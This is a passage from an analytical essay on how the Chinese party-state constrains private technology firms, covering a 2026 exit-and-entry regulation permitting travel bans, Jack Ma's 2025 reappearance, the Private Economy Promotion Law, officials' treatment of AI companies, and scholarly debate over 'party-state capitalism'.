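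A new regulation gives officials a firmer legal basis for some travel bans. The State Council issued it on 31 July 2026, effective 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that could endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets a range of six months to three years for two other kinds of ban but sets no limit for this one. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

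The two founders of Manus could not leave China in March 2026, before Article 4 was in force. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC therefore reads the article as a clear legal basis for a power that officials were already using.

The regulation does not explain the approvals Bloomberg described. Han Kun lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the regulation creates no general requirement for permission to leave. An Alibaba researcher who has broken no rule is outside Article 4, so the demand for approval presumably rests on unpublished instructions or other rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that outsiders will learn how widely officials use the new powers only from actual cases.

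A travel ban can put great pressure on an executive without interrupting the company's service. It can do this even after the company has moved abroad, as with Manus.

### Jack Ma's return

Ant's founder, Jack Ma, dropped out of sight for several months after his speech in October 2020, and then kept a low profile for years. There is no public evidence that anyone detained him. On 17 February 2025 he attended a symposium in Beijing where Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs. Ma sat in the front row but was not among the speakers, who included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei.

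Xi urged the entrepreneurs to "show their talent", Timsina reports, and RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes the meeting as a statement of support for private companies. Other founders could see from Ma's presence that disgrace need not be permanent. But anyone thinking of criticising regulators in public would also have noticed that Ma had by then given up control of Ant and that the company had never revived its share sale.

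### What the Private Economy Promotion Law changes

China's legislature passed its first basic law on private business on 30 April 2025, ten weeks after the symposium, and the law took effect on 20 May. Officials wanted to restore confidence after a serious fall in private investment. Brookings' *Will China’s Private Economy Promotion Law reassure its private sector?* attributes that fall partly to unstable policy and discriminatory enforcement.

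*China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (Horsley, 2025) says the law mostly repeats rights that companies already had. Article 45 bars new rules from applying retroactively, and Article 61 forbids unlawful fees and fines. Articles 71 to 73 impose personal sanctions on officials who treat private companies unlawfully. These provisions give companies clearer grounds to sue, but companies seldom sue regulators whose goodwill they need.

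Lawmakers also left out measures that might have restrained officials. An earlier draft required governments to report regularly to the legislature on their efforts to promote private business, but the final text does not. The law also does not guarantee compensation when a general change of policy ruins a business. In July 2021 the government ordered private tutoring companies to become non-profits, which destroyed billions of dollars in market value. Horsley's reading suggests that their owners would still have no claim under the new law, because compensation appears to depend on a specific promise or contract.

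Article 5 of the law requires private companies and their operators to support the party's leadership (The Diplomat, 2025), so the law does not weaken the party's position. The law does little for an executive who receives a phone call from the CAC, because an unpublished request leaves no decision to challenge in court.

### Does dependence on AI firms protect them?

The party-state needs private companies to compete with the United States in AI. Zhang told Hendrix that the government invests in the industry, supplies it with data and is a major customer. She also thinks the crackdown may have widened the technology gap it was partly meant to close, because Alibaba and Tencent lost most of their market value while American companies grew with the AI boom. The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* cites her view that officials have kept AI rules relaxed to give Chinese firms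 an advantage over foreign ones.

Officials seem reluctant to damage AI work. MIIT's penalty for Alibaba Cloud over the Log4j flaw was mild, and Beijing made exceptions to its chip restrictions when the companies ran short of computing power. But officials do not show the same restraint toward these companies' other businesses. In September 2026 regulators opened an investigation into a travel unit of Alibaba, which runs the country's largest AI cloud.

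That same month the CAC was also checking two AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, an American model, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA.

Dependence may also make officials stricter with individuals. Engineers who can build advanced models are scarce and could take their knowledge abroad, which gives Beijing a reason to keep them at home. But this could push ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, said in remarks quoted by Nusca that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

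### Are private firms an arm of the party?

Scholars disagree about what this says about private business in China. Blanchette (2020), in *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."*, argues that under Xi the line between state-owned and private companies has blurred "to the point of irrelevancy". He points to party organisations inside firms and to state funds that buy stakes in companies and steer money towards favoured industries. His "CCP Inc." is still a loose ecosystem in which many companies pursue their own aims and some clash with Beijing. His main claim is that nobody can say exactly where the party's influence ends and a company's own judgement begins.

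Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that large private firms resemble state-owned ones in their subsidies, closeness to officials and role in carrying out policy, so ownership is a poor guide to state control. Their argument also implies that the state controls its own companies less firmly than it appears to.

Other research finds that the party-state's influence is uneven and open to bargaining. Miller counted directives that Weibo disobeyed, and the study of four Guangdong companies found that their party committees differed widely. The firms Zhang calls "pliant" also bargain, since they accept orders but lobby over what the orders will require.

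Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023), in *The State and Capitalism in China*, take a middle position. They call the system "party-state capitalism" and agree that the party has extended its control, mainly to manage risks to its rule. But they find that this control is concentrated in critical sectors and large, politically important firms, while many smaller companies "remain meaningfully privatized". They trace the change to problems that predate Xi, and they describe open antagonism between the party-state and large technology companies.

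The middle position fits the cases best. Didi listed in New York against reported advice, and officials needed customs officers to keep Nvidia's chips out, so these companies are not simply an arm of the party. Firms can often negotiate how and when they comply, but the terms are very unequal because officials can end the negotiation, as they did with Ant.

Blanchette's point about blurred lines is harder to dismiss, because outsiders often can't tell obedience from self-interest. When Taobao finally accepted WeChat Pay, for example, they couldn't tell how much was due to official pressure and how much to competition.

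Pearson and colleagues say foreign governments have responded to this uncertainty with investment reviews and export restrictions. Those measures may push companies closer to the state. Zhang told Hendrix that American restrictions on Huawei and the telecoms company ZTE had aligned the companies' interests with the government's, since the companies and the government now wanted China to make its own technology.
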